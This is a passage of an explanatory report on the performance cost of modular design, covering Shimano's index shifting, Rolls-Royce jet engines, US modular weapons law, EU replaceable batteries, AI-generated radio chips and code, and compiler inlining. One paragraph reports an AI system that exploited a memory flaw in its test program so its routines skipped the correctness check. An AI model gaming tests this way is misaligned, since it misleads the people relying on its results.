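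Integration gave better quality when the modules depended heavily on each other, and independent makers did better when the modules were nearly separate. But the independent makers' products were more varied only if firms kept entering and leaving the industry. Each maker tailored its module to the best product then on the market, which tends to make products alike. Press and Geipel therefore expect variety to fall when independent firms make modular products in industries with strong winner-take-all competition and few newcomers.

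### Shimano's click

The bicycle industry is the clearest case of an integral design changing which firms won. *The Power of Integrality* (Fixson and Park, 2007) follows the makers of six drivetrain components from 1980 to 1990: shifters, derailleurs (which move the chain between sprockets), freewheels, chains, hubs and brake levers. In the early 1980s, over 50 firms made these parts, and more than half made three or fewer of the six. A mechanic could combine one firm's chain with another's derailleur, so the drivetrain was almost perfectly modular.

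Bicycle riders used to change gear by carefully adjusting a lever. In 1985 the Japanese company Shimano introduced index shifting, in which the lever clicks into preset positions that each line the chain up with a sprocket. To make this precise enough, Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain together. As it extended the system to cheaper models over the next two years, those four parts stopped working with other makers' components.

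The table shows how quickly the industry changed. The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. It is 1,000 for ten equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. The ranges cover the six types of component.

| Year | Road bikes with all six parts from one maker | Mountain bikes with all six parts from one maker | Herfindahl index, road | Herfindahl index, mountain |
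|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 13.4% | 7.0% | 1,150–2,700 | 1,310–4,350 |
| 1988 | 38.8% | 46.8% | 2,400–4,420 | 3,060–7,620 |
| 1990 | Over 90% | Over 90% | 4,150–4,220 | 6,380–6,790 |

In 1984 Shimano had between 12% and 20% of the road bike market, depending on the component. By 1990 it had over 55% for every component, and almost 80% for mountain bikes. Fixson and Park estimated these shares by counting the new models that used each firm's parts, in a database of bicycles that cost more than $150, so shares of sales may differ.

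They also looked for other explanations. The three largest makers bought similar amounts of advertising in the main US cycling magazine, and all three sold parts across the price range. Shimano's timing helped, because mountain biking was becoming popular and riders on rough ground especially value changing gear without taking their hands off the handlebars. Shimano also gave bicycle dealers the special tools they needed and sent technicians to train them.

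An earlier failure suggests that integration alone was not enough. In the early 1980s Shimano launched incompatible component sets designed for better aerodynamics. Most customers didn't value the improvement, and dealers resented having to buy new tools. Shimano went back to interchangeable parts. This fits the theory of Christensen and colleagues fairly well, since riders paid for integration only where the existing products fell short. But Fixson and Park point out that Shimano acted on its own initiative, while the theory starts with a rise in customers' needs.

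The role of performance itself is less clear. Small firms that made only chains or freewheels lost their market because their products no longer fitted, and would have lost it even if their products were as good as ever. Larger rivals could respond with complete systems of their own. SunTour introduced one in 1986 and Campagnolo in 1987, but by 1988 Shimano's system had 77% of the mountain bike market and SunTour's had 14%. Shimano's and SunTour's systems were both integral, so the architecture can't explain the gap between them. Fixson and Park think that rivals struggled to identify the source of Shimano's advantage and took several years to catch up. They did not measure how much better Shimano's system shifted.

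An integral product also did not force every rival to make all its own parts. Bigelow, Nickerson and Park (2019) report in *When and how to shift gears* that some firms made the new components themselves while others outsourced them, and that many of these arrangements changed over time.

Shimano's success is therefore better evidence about payoffs than about the size of the performance loss. Nobody has measured Shimano's performance advantage, but it was enough to transform the industry because customers wanted it and couldn't get it by adding one Shimano part to another maker's system.

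### Rolls-Royce's third shaft

Rolls-Royce's three-shaft jet engine seems to have won with the more modular design. According to Brusoni and colleagues, it grew from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds of thrust, while rivals needed new engine families. In the rivals' two-shaft engines, the fan shares a shaft with the first compressor, called the booster. The shaft has to turn fairly slowly to keep the fan's tips below the speed of sound, so the booster can't compress the air much and the high-pressure compressor has to do more of the compression.

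The top figure, 115,000 pounds of thrust, is for the Trent 8115, which Rolls-Royce proposed but airlines never flew. The company's most powerful engine in service, a version of the Trent XWB for the Airbus A350, produces 97,000 pounds. That makes the increase from 42,000 pounds a factor of 2.3 instead of 2.7.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a new family. Pratt & Whitney's two-shaft JT9D started at about 44,000 pounds of thrust, and its two-shaft successor, the PW4000, eventually reached about 98,000. Counted as one family, they grew in thrust by a factor of 2.2, almost as much as Rolls-Royce's engines in service. Rolls-Royce's engines also changed a great deal, so some of the difference may come from what each company called a new engine.

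Two-shaft engines later did very well. The thrust of General Electric's GE90 grew from about 77,000 pounds to 115,000. Buyers of early Boeing 777s could choose engines from all three makers, and Rolls-Royce's Trent 800 sold well. But in 1999 Boeing chose the GE90 as the only engine for its new long-range 777s. Rolls-Royce therefore could not supply engines for the 777-300ER, which became the best-selling version. General Electric had also agreed to share the cost of developing the aircraft, so Boeing did not choose on thrust or fuel consumption alone.

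Brusoni and colleagues cited Rolls-Royce's position as sole supplier for the Airbus A340-500 and A340-600 as a sign of its success. Airbus delivered about 130 of those aircraft, while Boeing delivered more than 800 of the 777-300ER. The A340 had four engines and the 777 had two, which probably mattered much more than the number of shafts in each engine.

Since then Rolls-Royce has been the only engine supplier for the A350 and the A330neo. On the Boeing 787, where airlines can choose, most have picked General Electric's two-shaft engine. Neither architecture has displaced the other, which suggests that the third shaft does not greatly reduce performance but also gives less of a lasting advantage than it seemed to in 2004.

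### Starting behind and catching up

Rolls-Royce's early success does show why a modular design might improve faster. Its engineers could make incremental changes to an existing architecture, mixing and matching components, instead of starting again. Suppose a modular design starts 10% behind an integral one but improves by 12% a year, while the integral one improves by 8%. They draw level after t years, when:

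0.9 × 1.12ᵗ = 1.08ᵗ

t = ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln(1.12 ÷ 1.08) = 2.9 years

After ten years the modular design is 29% ahead. But the result is very sensitive to the rates of improvement, which are made up for this example, and engineers can rarely predict the real rates.

| Modular design's starting gap | Integral design improves 8% a year | Integral design improves 11% a year | Integral design improves 12% a year |
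|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 years | 11.7 years | Never |
| 30% | 9.8 years | 39.8 years | Never |

The value of catching up depends on how users benefit from performance. If they benefit in proportion to it, users of the modular design are still worse off in total when it catches up after 2.9 years, because they have had the worse product until then. They break even after about 5.3 years. If performance only has to reach a threshold, the modular design has to reach that threshold but doesn't have to match the integral design.

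When a buyer chooses a supplier only once, later improvements can't change the outcome. Boeing's choice in 1999 settled who would supply engines for the 777-300ER for decades, so Rolls-Royce could not have won that business with a better engine three years later. Late improvement would have helped little more in the bicycle market. Three years after index shifting appeared, Shimano already had more than three quarters of the mountain bike market, and the supply of compatible parts from other makers was shrinking.

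The calculation also assumes that the modular design can keep improving at the same rate. It can't if its modules reach the limit of their interface, as faster memory chips do when a connector can't carry their signals. Similarly, in a simulation by Brusoni and colleagues, designers who changed one small module at a time improved quickly and then got stuck. The maker of the integral design may also copy the best new modules or use better design tools to close the gap in the rate of improvement.

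Some products can't be improved once they are in use, because nobody can replace their parts. The US military has come across several of these since Congress told it to make its weapons modular.

### Modular weapons by law

Since 2019, US law has required major weapons programmes to use a "modular open systems approach". This is meant to let the military replace a weapon's main components one at a time and buy the replacements from competing suppliers. Programmes must use the approach "to the maximum extent practicable" (govinfo, *Title 10—Armed Forces*). Congress extended the requirement to smaller programmes in 2021.

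The law applies to the interfaces between major components, so an engine or a radar can still have a highly integral design. It lists the benefits the approach should bring, including lower costs, shorter schedules, technical upgrades and weapons that work together. It sets no limit on how much range, speed or payload a programme may give up to get them.

A related provision comes closer to setting a threshold. According to PolicyRisk's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development*, the documents that define a major weapon must state the minimum capability it needs and how its performance might change over time. A programme could therefore accept a less capable first version if it expected to upgrade the weapon later. That makes sense for a bomber that will fly for decades, but is riskier for a weapon that may face its hardest fighting in its first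 year.

Congress once asked directly about lost performance. Counsel Stack's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions* includes a 2021 provision about software that translates messages between incompatible weapons. It required the Pentagon to evaluate whether the software caused any "substantial performance loss in communication". The evaluation covered one technology for linking systems, not the effect of modularity on weapons in general.

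The fullest review of the rule is *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It examined 20 programmes, 14 of which reported using the approach to at least some extent. None of the 20 could document a formal analysis of its costs and benefits. Pentagon officials told the auditors they had no agreed method for making one.

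Those who opted out of modular design mostly cited money and time. The programme to fit a new radar to the B-52 bomber first planned a modular design that would accept new technology past 2050. Officials dropped that plan after being told to use an existing radar, because they estimated that making it modular would cost $40–60 million and might delay the work. The radar still fell ten months behind schedule, partly because of failed tests. If a modular radar had saved $20 million on each later upgrade, three upgrades would have recovered the full $60 million, ignoring interest.

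Two satellites in a weather programme were a better candidate for an exemption. Officials decided that upgrading them after launch would be too expensive, so replaceable parts would bring little benefit. Pentagon engineers replied that other satellite programmes could have reused the components. Both arguments are about money rather than whether modular satellites would have been heavier or performed worse.

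The Navy and the Air Force are each developing a new missile from the same older one, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The Navy decided against a modular design, citing cost and schedule. Air Force leaders insisted on a modular design for their missile, which also has to fit inside the F-35A fighter. They expect it to take longer and cost more to develop but to be much cheaper and quicker to upgrade. Comparing the range, weight and payload of the two missiles might show how much performance was lost to modularity, if engineers could allow for the different shape. GAO compared only their funding and their choice of approach.

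GAO thinks that programmes pay too much attention to short-term costs, since development and purchase may account for only about 30% of a weapon's lifetime cost. It heard of savings from upgrades to the P-8A patrol aircraft and to submarine combat systems. An analysis for the Army's aviation programmes also pointed to savings, but nobody had validated it. Evidence for the benefits of modularity is therefore almost as limited as that for its penalties.

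In one case, a bidder's description of its architecture decided the outcome. The Army made the quality of the modular approach one of its criteria for a new assault aircraft, and in 2022 it chose Bell's design at about $8.1 billion over a Sikorsky and Boeing design at about $4.4 billion. The Army had ruled the cheaper bid unacceptable because it gave too little detail about how the aircraft's functions were divided among its systems. The Army therefore never weighed that aircraft's flying performance against its architecture. Federal auditors upheld the decision the next year.

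Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, reports that Congress strengthened the definition in the defence act of December 2025 to require non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces, but still did not require the approach across all programmes.

### Replaceable batteries in the European Union

The European Union's Batteries Regulation of 2023 affects far more products. From February 2027, it is due to require that owners be able to remove and replace the portable batteries in most products with ordinary tools. For electric bicycles and scooters, an independent professional must be able to replace the battery and the individual cells inside it. These requirements don't cover electric car batteries, so carmakers can go on building packs without modules.

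Its exemptions mostly concern safety. Products designed to be washed or used in water, such as electric toothbrushes, and some medical equipment can have batteries that only a professional can replace. Products that need an uninterrupted power supply can keep a permanently connected battery if safety or data would otherwise be at risk. A manufacturer can't claim an exemption just because a replaceable battery would make a product heavier or thicker.

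Separate EU rules for phones and tablets, which have applied since June 2025, let manufacturers offer durability in place of modularity. A manufacturer can fit a battery that the owner can't replace if it still holds at least 83% of its original capacity after 500 full charges and 80% after 1,000, and if the device keeps out dust and survives half an hour under a metre of water.

Samsung's rugged XCover phones have both a removable battery and water resistance, but they are thicker than most phones and often hold less charge than thinner ones. They are also built to survive drops, so the removable battery alone can't explain the difference.

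Suppose a removable battery needs a stiff plastic shell that takes up 12% of the space available. A phone that would have run for 24 hours then runs for about 21. Someone who charges it every night won't notice, but someone who needs 22 hours will run out of power.

The comparison changes as the batteries age. If both kinds lose 20% of their capacity over 1,000 charges at a steady rate, the sealed phone has the higher average capacity for roughly the first 1,600 charges. After that, the modular phone has the higher average if its owner replaces the battery every 500 charges. At one charge a day, 1,600 charges take about four and a half years, and many people buy another phone before then.

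These figures are invented. The general rule is not yet in force, so nobody has measured how much it will shorten battery life or add thickness across the products it covers.

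## Do AI design generators produce modular designs, and what does constraining them cost?

Requiring AI-generated designs to be modular would sacrifice little performance if the generators produced modular designs anyway. Whether they do depends largely on how they work. Some generators search directly through possible shapes or circuits and keep whatever scores best, so they favor modular designs only when modularity improves the score. Language models learn from human work, which is usually already divided into parts, and they tend to reuse those divisions.

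### Circuits that evolved with and without modules

The best-controlled experiments used small simulated circuits. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved populations of logic circuits with four inputs each. In each generation, the program kept the circuits that gave the most correct answers, copied them with random changes, and tested the copies. One goal was to output a 1 if the first two inputs differed from each other and the last two did too.

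This problem has an obvious modular solution: one block of gates compares the first pair, another compares the second pair, and a few more gates combine the results. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits came to give the right answers, but their wiring was tangled and had no clear modules.

Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between "both pairs differ" and "at least one pair differs". The circuits now evolved a separate block for each pair, because a modular circuit could adapt to the new goal by changing only its last few gates. When the goal stopped changing, the circuits lost their modularity again, because the non-modular circuits that could meet the goal far outnumbered the modular ones.

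In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson produced modules without changing the goal. They evolved small neural networks to detect, from eight pixels, whether the left and right halves each contained an object. Some runs rewarded only accuracy, while others also favoured networks with less wiring. Their measure of modularity, Q, is the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share expected by chance. Two equal groups with no links between them score 0.5.

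| Experiment | Condition | Modularity | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashtan and Alon | Fixed goal | Low, with no clear blocks | Met the goal |
| Kashtan and Alon | Goals that switched but shared their parts | High, with a block for each pair of inputs | Met each goal within a few generations of a switch |
| Clune and colleagues | Accuracy only | Q of 0.18 | 98% correct |
| Clune and colleagues | Accuracy and less wiring | Q of 0.42 | 100% correct |

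The pressure to save wiring made the networks both more modular and slightly more accurate. Clune and colleagues suggested that a network with fewer connections has fewer settings to get right, so evolution can find good settings more easily. Similarly, in the search models, a simple interface helped a designer who could try only a few changes.

The experiment could hardly have found a lasting penalty, though, because its conditions favored modularity in ways that don't apply to a radio chip. The left and right halves of the problem are separate until the last step, so a modular network can score 100%, and no other network can do better. The connections between modules also added no mass and wasted no power.

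### Radio chips made of pixels

A radio chip combines transistors with patterned metal that splits, joins and redirects signals. Engineers usually make the metal parts from familiar templates, such as coils and straight lines. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and IIT Madras published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing these parts without templates. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, a conference paper by Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, had described a version of the method earlier that year.

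They divided a 0.4 mm square of chip into a 25 by 25 grid of pixels, each either metal or empty, which allows 2⁶²⁵ (about 10¹⁸⁸) layouts. Accurately simulating the physics of each one would take far too long, so they trained a neural network to approximate the simulator, first on about 200,000 quick, rough simulations and then on a set of more precise ones. For any layout, the network predicts how much of a signal entering at one port comes out at each of the others, at nine frequencies from 24 to 80 GHz.

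A genetic algorithm then searches for a good layout. In each generation, it scores 4,096 layouts and carries the best eight into the next generation unchanged. It fills each remaining place by combining parts of two high-scoring layouts and making some random changes. The search can get through 100 generations, or roughly 400,000 layouts, in about five minutes.

Karahan and colleagues used the method to design a splitter and a combiner for a two-stage amplifier, then measured the finished chip. The amplifier increased the signal's power 56-fold at its best frequency and at least 28-fold from 23.6 to 37.3 GHz.

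The splitter is an example of function sharing, because it both divides the signal between two arms and matches the input to the transistors so that less of the signal bounces back. The layouts also depend on the parts around them, because the search accounted for stray capacitance elsewhere in the circuit. An engineer who changed the transistors would probably need a new layout, although that is often true of conventional radio circuits too.

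However, each pixel structure has only a few ports, in fixed positions, so an engineer can treat it as a single part of the amplifier. Karahan and colleagues also connected the two stages with conventional lines. The amplifier is therefore a chain of recognisable parts, although nobody designed the interiors of two of them piece by piece.

Sengupta told The Engineer, a British trade magazine, that people "cannot really understand" such structures. He also said the AI produces some faulty designs, which human designers still have to correct.

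### Comparisons with conventional amplifiers

An earlier amplifier from the same group shows how hard it is to tell where a performance gain comes from. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) reports that the amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz with an efficiency of 16–24.7%. According to Liu, Karahan and Sengupta, this was the widest frequency range of any reported silicon amplifier for such frequencies with a peak efficiency above 20%.

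That is a demanding comparison, but other teams' amplifiers differ in much more than the shape of their metal. The 2023 paper argues that there is no reason to expect template-based designs to be close to the best possible. This seems plausible, because the templates cover few of the possible layouts, but it doesn't establish how much performance is lost by using them.

In a Doherty amplifier, two transistors share the work so that the amplifier stays efficient when it transmits well below full power. Their outputs meet in a combiner, which designers traditionally build as a series of separate networks for jobs such as matching and phase adjustment. In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) replaced these networks with a single structure of 15 by 15 pixels. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty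 Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes another pixel combiner that does four jobs in one piece.

Zhou and colleagues first calculated what the whole combiner had to do, then searched for a layout that did it. A team in 2016 had used the same kind of calculation but built its combiner from conventional elements. Both teams therefore designed the combiner as a whole, but only Zhou's team gave up conventional shapes. Efficiency in the table is the share of supply power that leaves the amplifier as signal.

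| Amplifier | Frequency | Efficiency at full power | Efficiency at about an eighth of full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional elements, 2016 | 1.95 GHz | 68% | 52% |
| Pixels, first prototype | 2.75 GHz | 74% | 55% |
| Pixels, second prototype | 2.75 GHz | 76% | 51–52% |
| Conventional elements with an extra technique (harmonic injection), 2022 | 1.80 GHz | 68% | 64% |

At reduced power, the pixel designs did about as well as the 2016 amplifier and clearly worse than the 2022 one. With a realistic phone signal, the 2016 amplifier averaged about 55% efficiency and the pixel designs 51–54%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pixel designs because they ran at a higher frequency, which usually makes high efficiency harder. Still, there is little sign that conventional shapes lose much performance in this kind of amplifier. The comparison doesn't show how much using separate networks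 for each job would reduce performance, because neither team used them.

The two prototypes also had quite different layouts, although Zhou and colleagues designed both for the same target. If many layouts perform about equally well, an engineer could perhaps pick one that is more modular, or at least easier to understand, and lose very little performance. Zhou and colleagues did not look for such a layout.

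The method may do more to shorten design time than to improve performance. According to The Engineer, it produces complex structures in minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks. Electronics For You, another trade publication, reported in 2026 that the Princeton group's layouts matched those of experienced engineers and in some cases outperformed them.

### From single parts to whole chips

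These generators are being used to design more of the chip. In 2025 a public-private consortium awarded nearly $10 million to a team led by Sengupta to automate radio chip design, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*. The group had already presented amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz that year in *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*.

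*End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) describes a generator for radio chips that is itself modular. One AI system chooses how to arrange the transistor circuits and sets their values, and another designs the metal structures that connect them. Human designers also divide the work between circuits and metal. The two strongly affect each other, which is one reason radio chips take people a long time to design.

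A group at the University of Southern California uses full simulations instead of a learned simulator. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes how Vinay Chenna's program starts from a shape people can read, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random. It runs a simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. Chenna estimates that generating enough data to train a neural network would have taken decades, because his layouts use up to seven layers of metal.

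Tower Semiconductor has manufactured some of the chips. In one amplifier, each stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but the stages work well together. Someone who judged the stages separately might have rejected all of them. Chenna's supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years and says he can't explain why the program's designs are better than his own.

The improvement may not come only from abandoning conventional shapes. Gruet attributes much of the chips' higher performance and smaller size to the extra metal layers, which earlier pixel designs lacked. The program also tries thousands of variations, far more than an engineer could. An engineer who had the same layers and could test as many conventional shapes might close part of the gap.

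Such layouts may also have more structure than people assume. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave pixel layouts to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as rows of text characters, without a calculator or simulator, in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* The model correctly identified the electrical connections in all 22 layouts, except for one isolated pixel that it missed. It could describe every layout from the genetic algorithm as mostly a chain of ordinary components.

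Those descriptions were approximate. The model predicted features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it identified the intended operating frequency of only three of the eight designs. Zhou and Sengupta then asked it to repair seven designs that had missed their targets. It could change up to 12 pixels and had five simulations to check its work. All seven designs improved, and five met their targets.

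In one design, the model identified a patch of metal connected only to the ground. It changed two pixels to disconnect the patch from the ground and join it to the signal path, which reduced the share of power lost from 17% to 10%. Across all its edits, the model correctly predicted whether losses would rise or fall in 21 of 26 cases, so a reader can foresee the effects of at least some small changes. But Zhou and Sengupta did not test how many designs a simple search could have repaired with the same number of simulations.

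### Language models that design AI methods

Language models start from human designs instead of random pixels. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the models stray from those designs. They gave AI agents six research tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs, detecting emotions in text and forecasting the weather. Each agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions.

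The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro or GLM 5.2; Codex and MLEvolve, both with GPT-5.5; and Gemini CLI with Gemini Flash 3.5. Each tried every task with and without a set of papers and code written by humans, which made 72 configurations. Stronger models have since been released, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Zhou and Sengupta used.

To compare the designs, Yang and colleagues collected 327 published human methods and divided them into modules, or steps that do the same job in different methods. For each module they listed the options people had used. They defined the distance between two methods as the number of modules in which the two use different options.

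Ten of the 72 configurations matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on the emotion task. Yang and colleagues found that 45.3% of the agents' methods used the same option in every module as some human method, and another 28.4% differed from one in only one module. Overall, 96.8% fit the module structures derived from human work.

The 96.8% includes methods that used a new option in an existing module, because Yang and colleagues added each such option to the list and counted the method as inside the human structure. New options made up 4.7% of the agents' choices. The other 3.2% of methods, 23 in all, didn't fit the module structure, and none ranked in the top quarter for its task.

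If not fitting did not affect performance and the 23 results were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 750 (0.75²³). One agent's successive attempts are often alike, so the results were not fully independent and the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

The study gives a rough estimate of how one kind of modularity rule would have affected performance. If Yang and colleagues had rejected every method that didn't fit the human module structure, they would have lost those 23 methods, but the best performance on each task would have stayed the same.

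Larger changes within the structure sometimes improved performance. The best weather forecaster differed from the nearest human method in three modules, and its error was about 5% lower than the best human result. But MLEvolve, which departed furthest from human methods, did poorly overall. More than half of its methods differed from every human method in at least three modules. Codex, which used the same underlying model, stayed much closer to human methods. It ranked level with MLEvolve without the human papers and above it with them.

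Yang and colleagues didn't measure coupling, so a method could fit their list of modules even if its code was badly tangled. A stronger model with more time might also find unusual methods that work better. In a typical configuration, the agents' submissions covered only three or four combinations of options.

All ten successful configurations did best by averaging or otherwise combining the predictions of several models. This is a fairly modular way to improve performance, because a programmer can add or remove one model without redesigning the others. It also takes more computing, which the accuracy scores don't measure.

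### AI-written programs

An AI-written program can resemble a human one and still be hard to change. In 2025, GitClear, which sells code-analysis software, examined 211 million changed lines of code. Between 2021 and 2024, as AI assistants spread, the share of changes that were copied and pasted rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. The share that moved existing code, as programmers do when they reorganise a program, fell from about 25% to under 10%.

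Copied code makes a program less modular in Parnas's sense. If the same decision appears in five places, a programmer who changes it has to find all five, even if each is inside a tidy module. But GitClear's figures show only that the two trends happened together. Programmers may have had other reasons to reorganise less.

*Echoes of AI* (Markus Borg and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers, found no such damage. One group added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then extended the code without AI. They worked slightly faster on code written with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The task was small, so the experiment is weak evidence about a program that AI has been changing for years.

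Some generators write routines for graphics processors and similar chips, where speed matters more than readability. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, repeatedly changes a program and keeps the versions that score best. Programmers mark which parts it may edit, so they can keep the interfaces fixed and still let it search freely for better code behind them.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications, which made an important routine 23% faster on average and shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also made another routine 32% faster by editing compiler-generated intermediate code, which engineers don't normally edit by hand. Because these edits were below the level at which people usually organise a program, the source code could stay as modular as before.

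In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI had written graphics routines with very large speedups, but outside users soon found that some were faulty. The AI had exploited a memory flaw in the testing program that let some routines avoid the check for correct answers. The routine and its test were supposed to be independent, but they shared memory. Applying a modularity rule only to the routine would not have revealed this.

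### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies compares a modern engineering design generator's output with and without a requirement that the designs be modular. Clune and colleagues came closest, but they rewarded short wiring rather than modules, and their networks were tiny. The amplifier comparisons don't separate the effects of architecture from those of different transistors, frequencies and design teams.

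The Princeton method would suit such an experiment well because its searches are fast. A team could choose one amplifier and search for its combiner under three sets of rules.

| Version | Rule | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Any pattern of pixels | What is the best the search can find? |
| Modular | A separate area for each function, joined by standard connections | How much performance does modularity give up? |
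| Conventional | Only standard coils and lines, which may share functions | How much do conventional shapes give up? |

A shape's familiarity doesn't determine whether it is modular or integral, so without the third version, a team might blame modularity for a loss that came from using ordinary coils.

A modular combiner could lose power because the signal has to pass through several structures. Suppose each of three separate networks loses 0.6 decibels. Together they lose 1.8 decibels, so 66% of the power gets through. A single structure that loses 1.2 decibels lets 76% through, so the modular amplifier delivers 13% less power. These losses are invented, and a good search might find modular networks that lose less.

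A genetic algorithm finds a different layout each time, so one search under each rule would not be enough. Zhou and colleagues' two prototypes had the same target, but their efficiencies differed by three or four percentage points at reduced power. If results typically vary by two points from run to run, a team would need about 63 searches under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. At five minutes each, the 189 searches for all three rules would take about 16 hours.

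The team would then have to check the best designs with an accurate simulator and build several of them. Zhou and colleagues' simulations predicted an efficiency above 60% at reduced power, but their prototypes reached only 51–55%. If the free designs rely more than the modular ones on effects that the simulator gets wrong, a simulation-only comparison would exaggerate the performance lost to modularity.

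The searches should also vary in length. A modular rule leaves fewer layouts to try, so it may help in a five-minute search but hurt in a week-long one. The team could also test the benefit of modularity by hiding the same kind of fault in designs from each group and timing how long engineers take to find it.

### Choosing among strange-looking drones

Even if a generator is free to produce any design, the people choosing among its designs may prefer familiar ones. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested this in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* with 156 students at a US university, including 29 drone hobbyists. The students had to choose the best drone for jobs such as monitoring wildfires from sets of two, eight or 16 AI-generated designs. They chose from each set three times, using pictures alone, performance figures alone, and both together.

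Xu and colleagues used a flight simulator to work out each drone's performance, then ranked the drones on hover time, maximum lift, carrying capacity and cost, weighted equally. Students did best with the numbers alone and worst with the pictures alone. Adding pictures to the numbers generally made choices worse, although for the hobbyists the difference was not significant with 16 designs. Both groups also chose less accurately from eight or 16 drones than from two.

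The pictures drew people towards symmetrical drones with all their propellers level with the body. When there were two designs, 155 people chose the better but odder-looking one from the numbers alone, and 55 of them switched to the conventional drone after seeing the pictures as well. When there were 16 designs, 66 people picked the best drone from the numbers, and 14 of them then switched to one particular conventional design.

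Some of those who switched may have had good reasons. One student wrote of the drone with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life." The simulator could have missed problems visible in a picture, such as difficult maintenance or poor handling in a crosswind. Xu and colleagues did not build the drones, so they couldn't tell how often the students' doubts were justified.

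Preferring familiar shapes is also different from preferring modular designs. The generator built all the drones from off-the-shelf components, so even a lopsided one might have parts its owner could easily replace. A reviewer who rejected it for its looks could give up performance without getting a more modular drone.

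## Can a design be modular for its reviewers and integral in operation?

People can review a modular version of a design and run a more integral one. Programmers write software in separate functions and files, and a compiler removes many of the boundaries when it translates the source into machine code. Users get some of the speed of an integral program, while programmers still have modular source to read and change. Designers of most other products have no equivalent of a compiler. They can still reduce the performance loss by using fewer and larger modules, by sealing an integral block inside a modular product, or by proving that an integral design has the properties that matter.

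### Merging two functions

Suppose a shop's program has two short functions in separate files. One works out how many tins are in a delivery of boxes, and the other works out the total for two equal deliveries:

tins(boxes) = 4 × boxes

two_deliveries(boxes) = tins(boxes) + tins(boxes)

If the compiler translates each file separately, the second function has to call the first one twice, because "tins" might also do something else, such as adding a line to a log, and the second file doesn't show whether it does. For each call the processor has to save some values, jump to another part of memory and jump back. The whole calculation typically takes more than a dozen machine instructions.

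If the compiler has both files, it can copy the body of "tins" into the function that calls it, a step called inlining. The sum becomes 4 × boxes + 4 × boxes, which simplifies to 8 × boxes. Multiplying by eight shifts a binary number three places to the left, so the calculation now takes one instruction, plus one to return the result.

The machine code no longer contains a call, a boundary or the number four, so nobody reading it could tell that the shop packs four tins to a box. In the source code, that decision is still hidden inside one function, as Parnas recommended. If the shop switches to six tins, a programmer edits one line and recompiles the program.

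### What merging gains

Compilers traditionally optimised one file at a time. Jambor, Hubička and colleagues, in *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15*, call this division "a profound barrier to optimization". GCC, a widely used free compiler, addresses the problem with link-time optimisation. It first translates each file into an intermediate language instead of machine code. When the build joins the files, GCC analyses the whole program, chooses which functions to inline across files, and then produces machine code.

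Merging files usually makes programs a few per cent faster. Arm's *Potential Gains* reports an average improvement of 3.4% on a standard set of integer benchmarks, and 11% on the program that gained most. Jambor and colleagues measured 15.6% on the same benchmarks with a different processor and settings, but that figure is too high for merging alone because they also used profiling, in which a trial run shows the compiler which parts of a program are busiest.

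Programs that mostly do arithmetic in a few busy loops gained little from link-time optimisation. Programmers had often written them to run fast when compiled file by file, so fewer dependencies crossed between files. Link-time optimisation makes it less necessary to write code this way, and Jambor and colleagues point out that programmers can now divide code by its logic.

Programmers can't merge parts of a program and also keep those parts separately replaceable in the finished product. Many programs load some of their functions from shared libraries, which users can update separately. A compiler can't safely inline such a function, because the version present during compilation may not be the one that runs. Glek and Hubička (2010) explain in *Optimizing real-world applications with GCC Link Time Optimization* that this basically disables optimisation across those functions.

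A compiler also leaves the programmer's overall design unchanged. When Huawei merged two services of its HongMeng operating system, inlining could have removed the slow crossing between them, but not their duplicate records of cached files, which engineers had to redesign.

Programmers mostly work on the unmerged version. According to *mold* (2026), which describes a fast tool for joining compiled files, they typically use link-time optimisation only for the builds they release. This is partly because merging is slow and separate code is easier to debug. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* explains that a programmer can stop an unoptimised program between two statements, change a variable, and get the result they would expect from the source. The merged tins calculation has no point between its two calls where a programmer could stop it.

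So the program people test every day differs from the one they ship. For example, if two files contain conflicting definitions of the same thing, the program may work when the compiler handles the files separately but fail when it merges them. Jambor and colleagues report that such mistakes cause trouble significantly more often after merging, so testers need to try the release build too.

### Flattened chips and scheduled images

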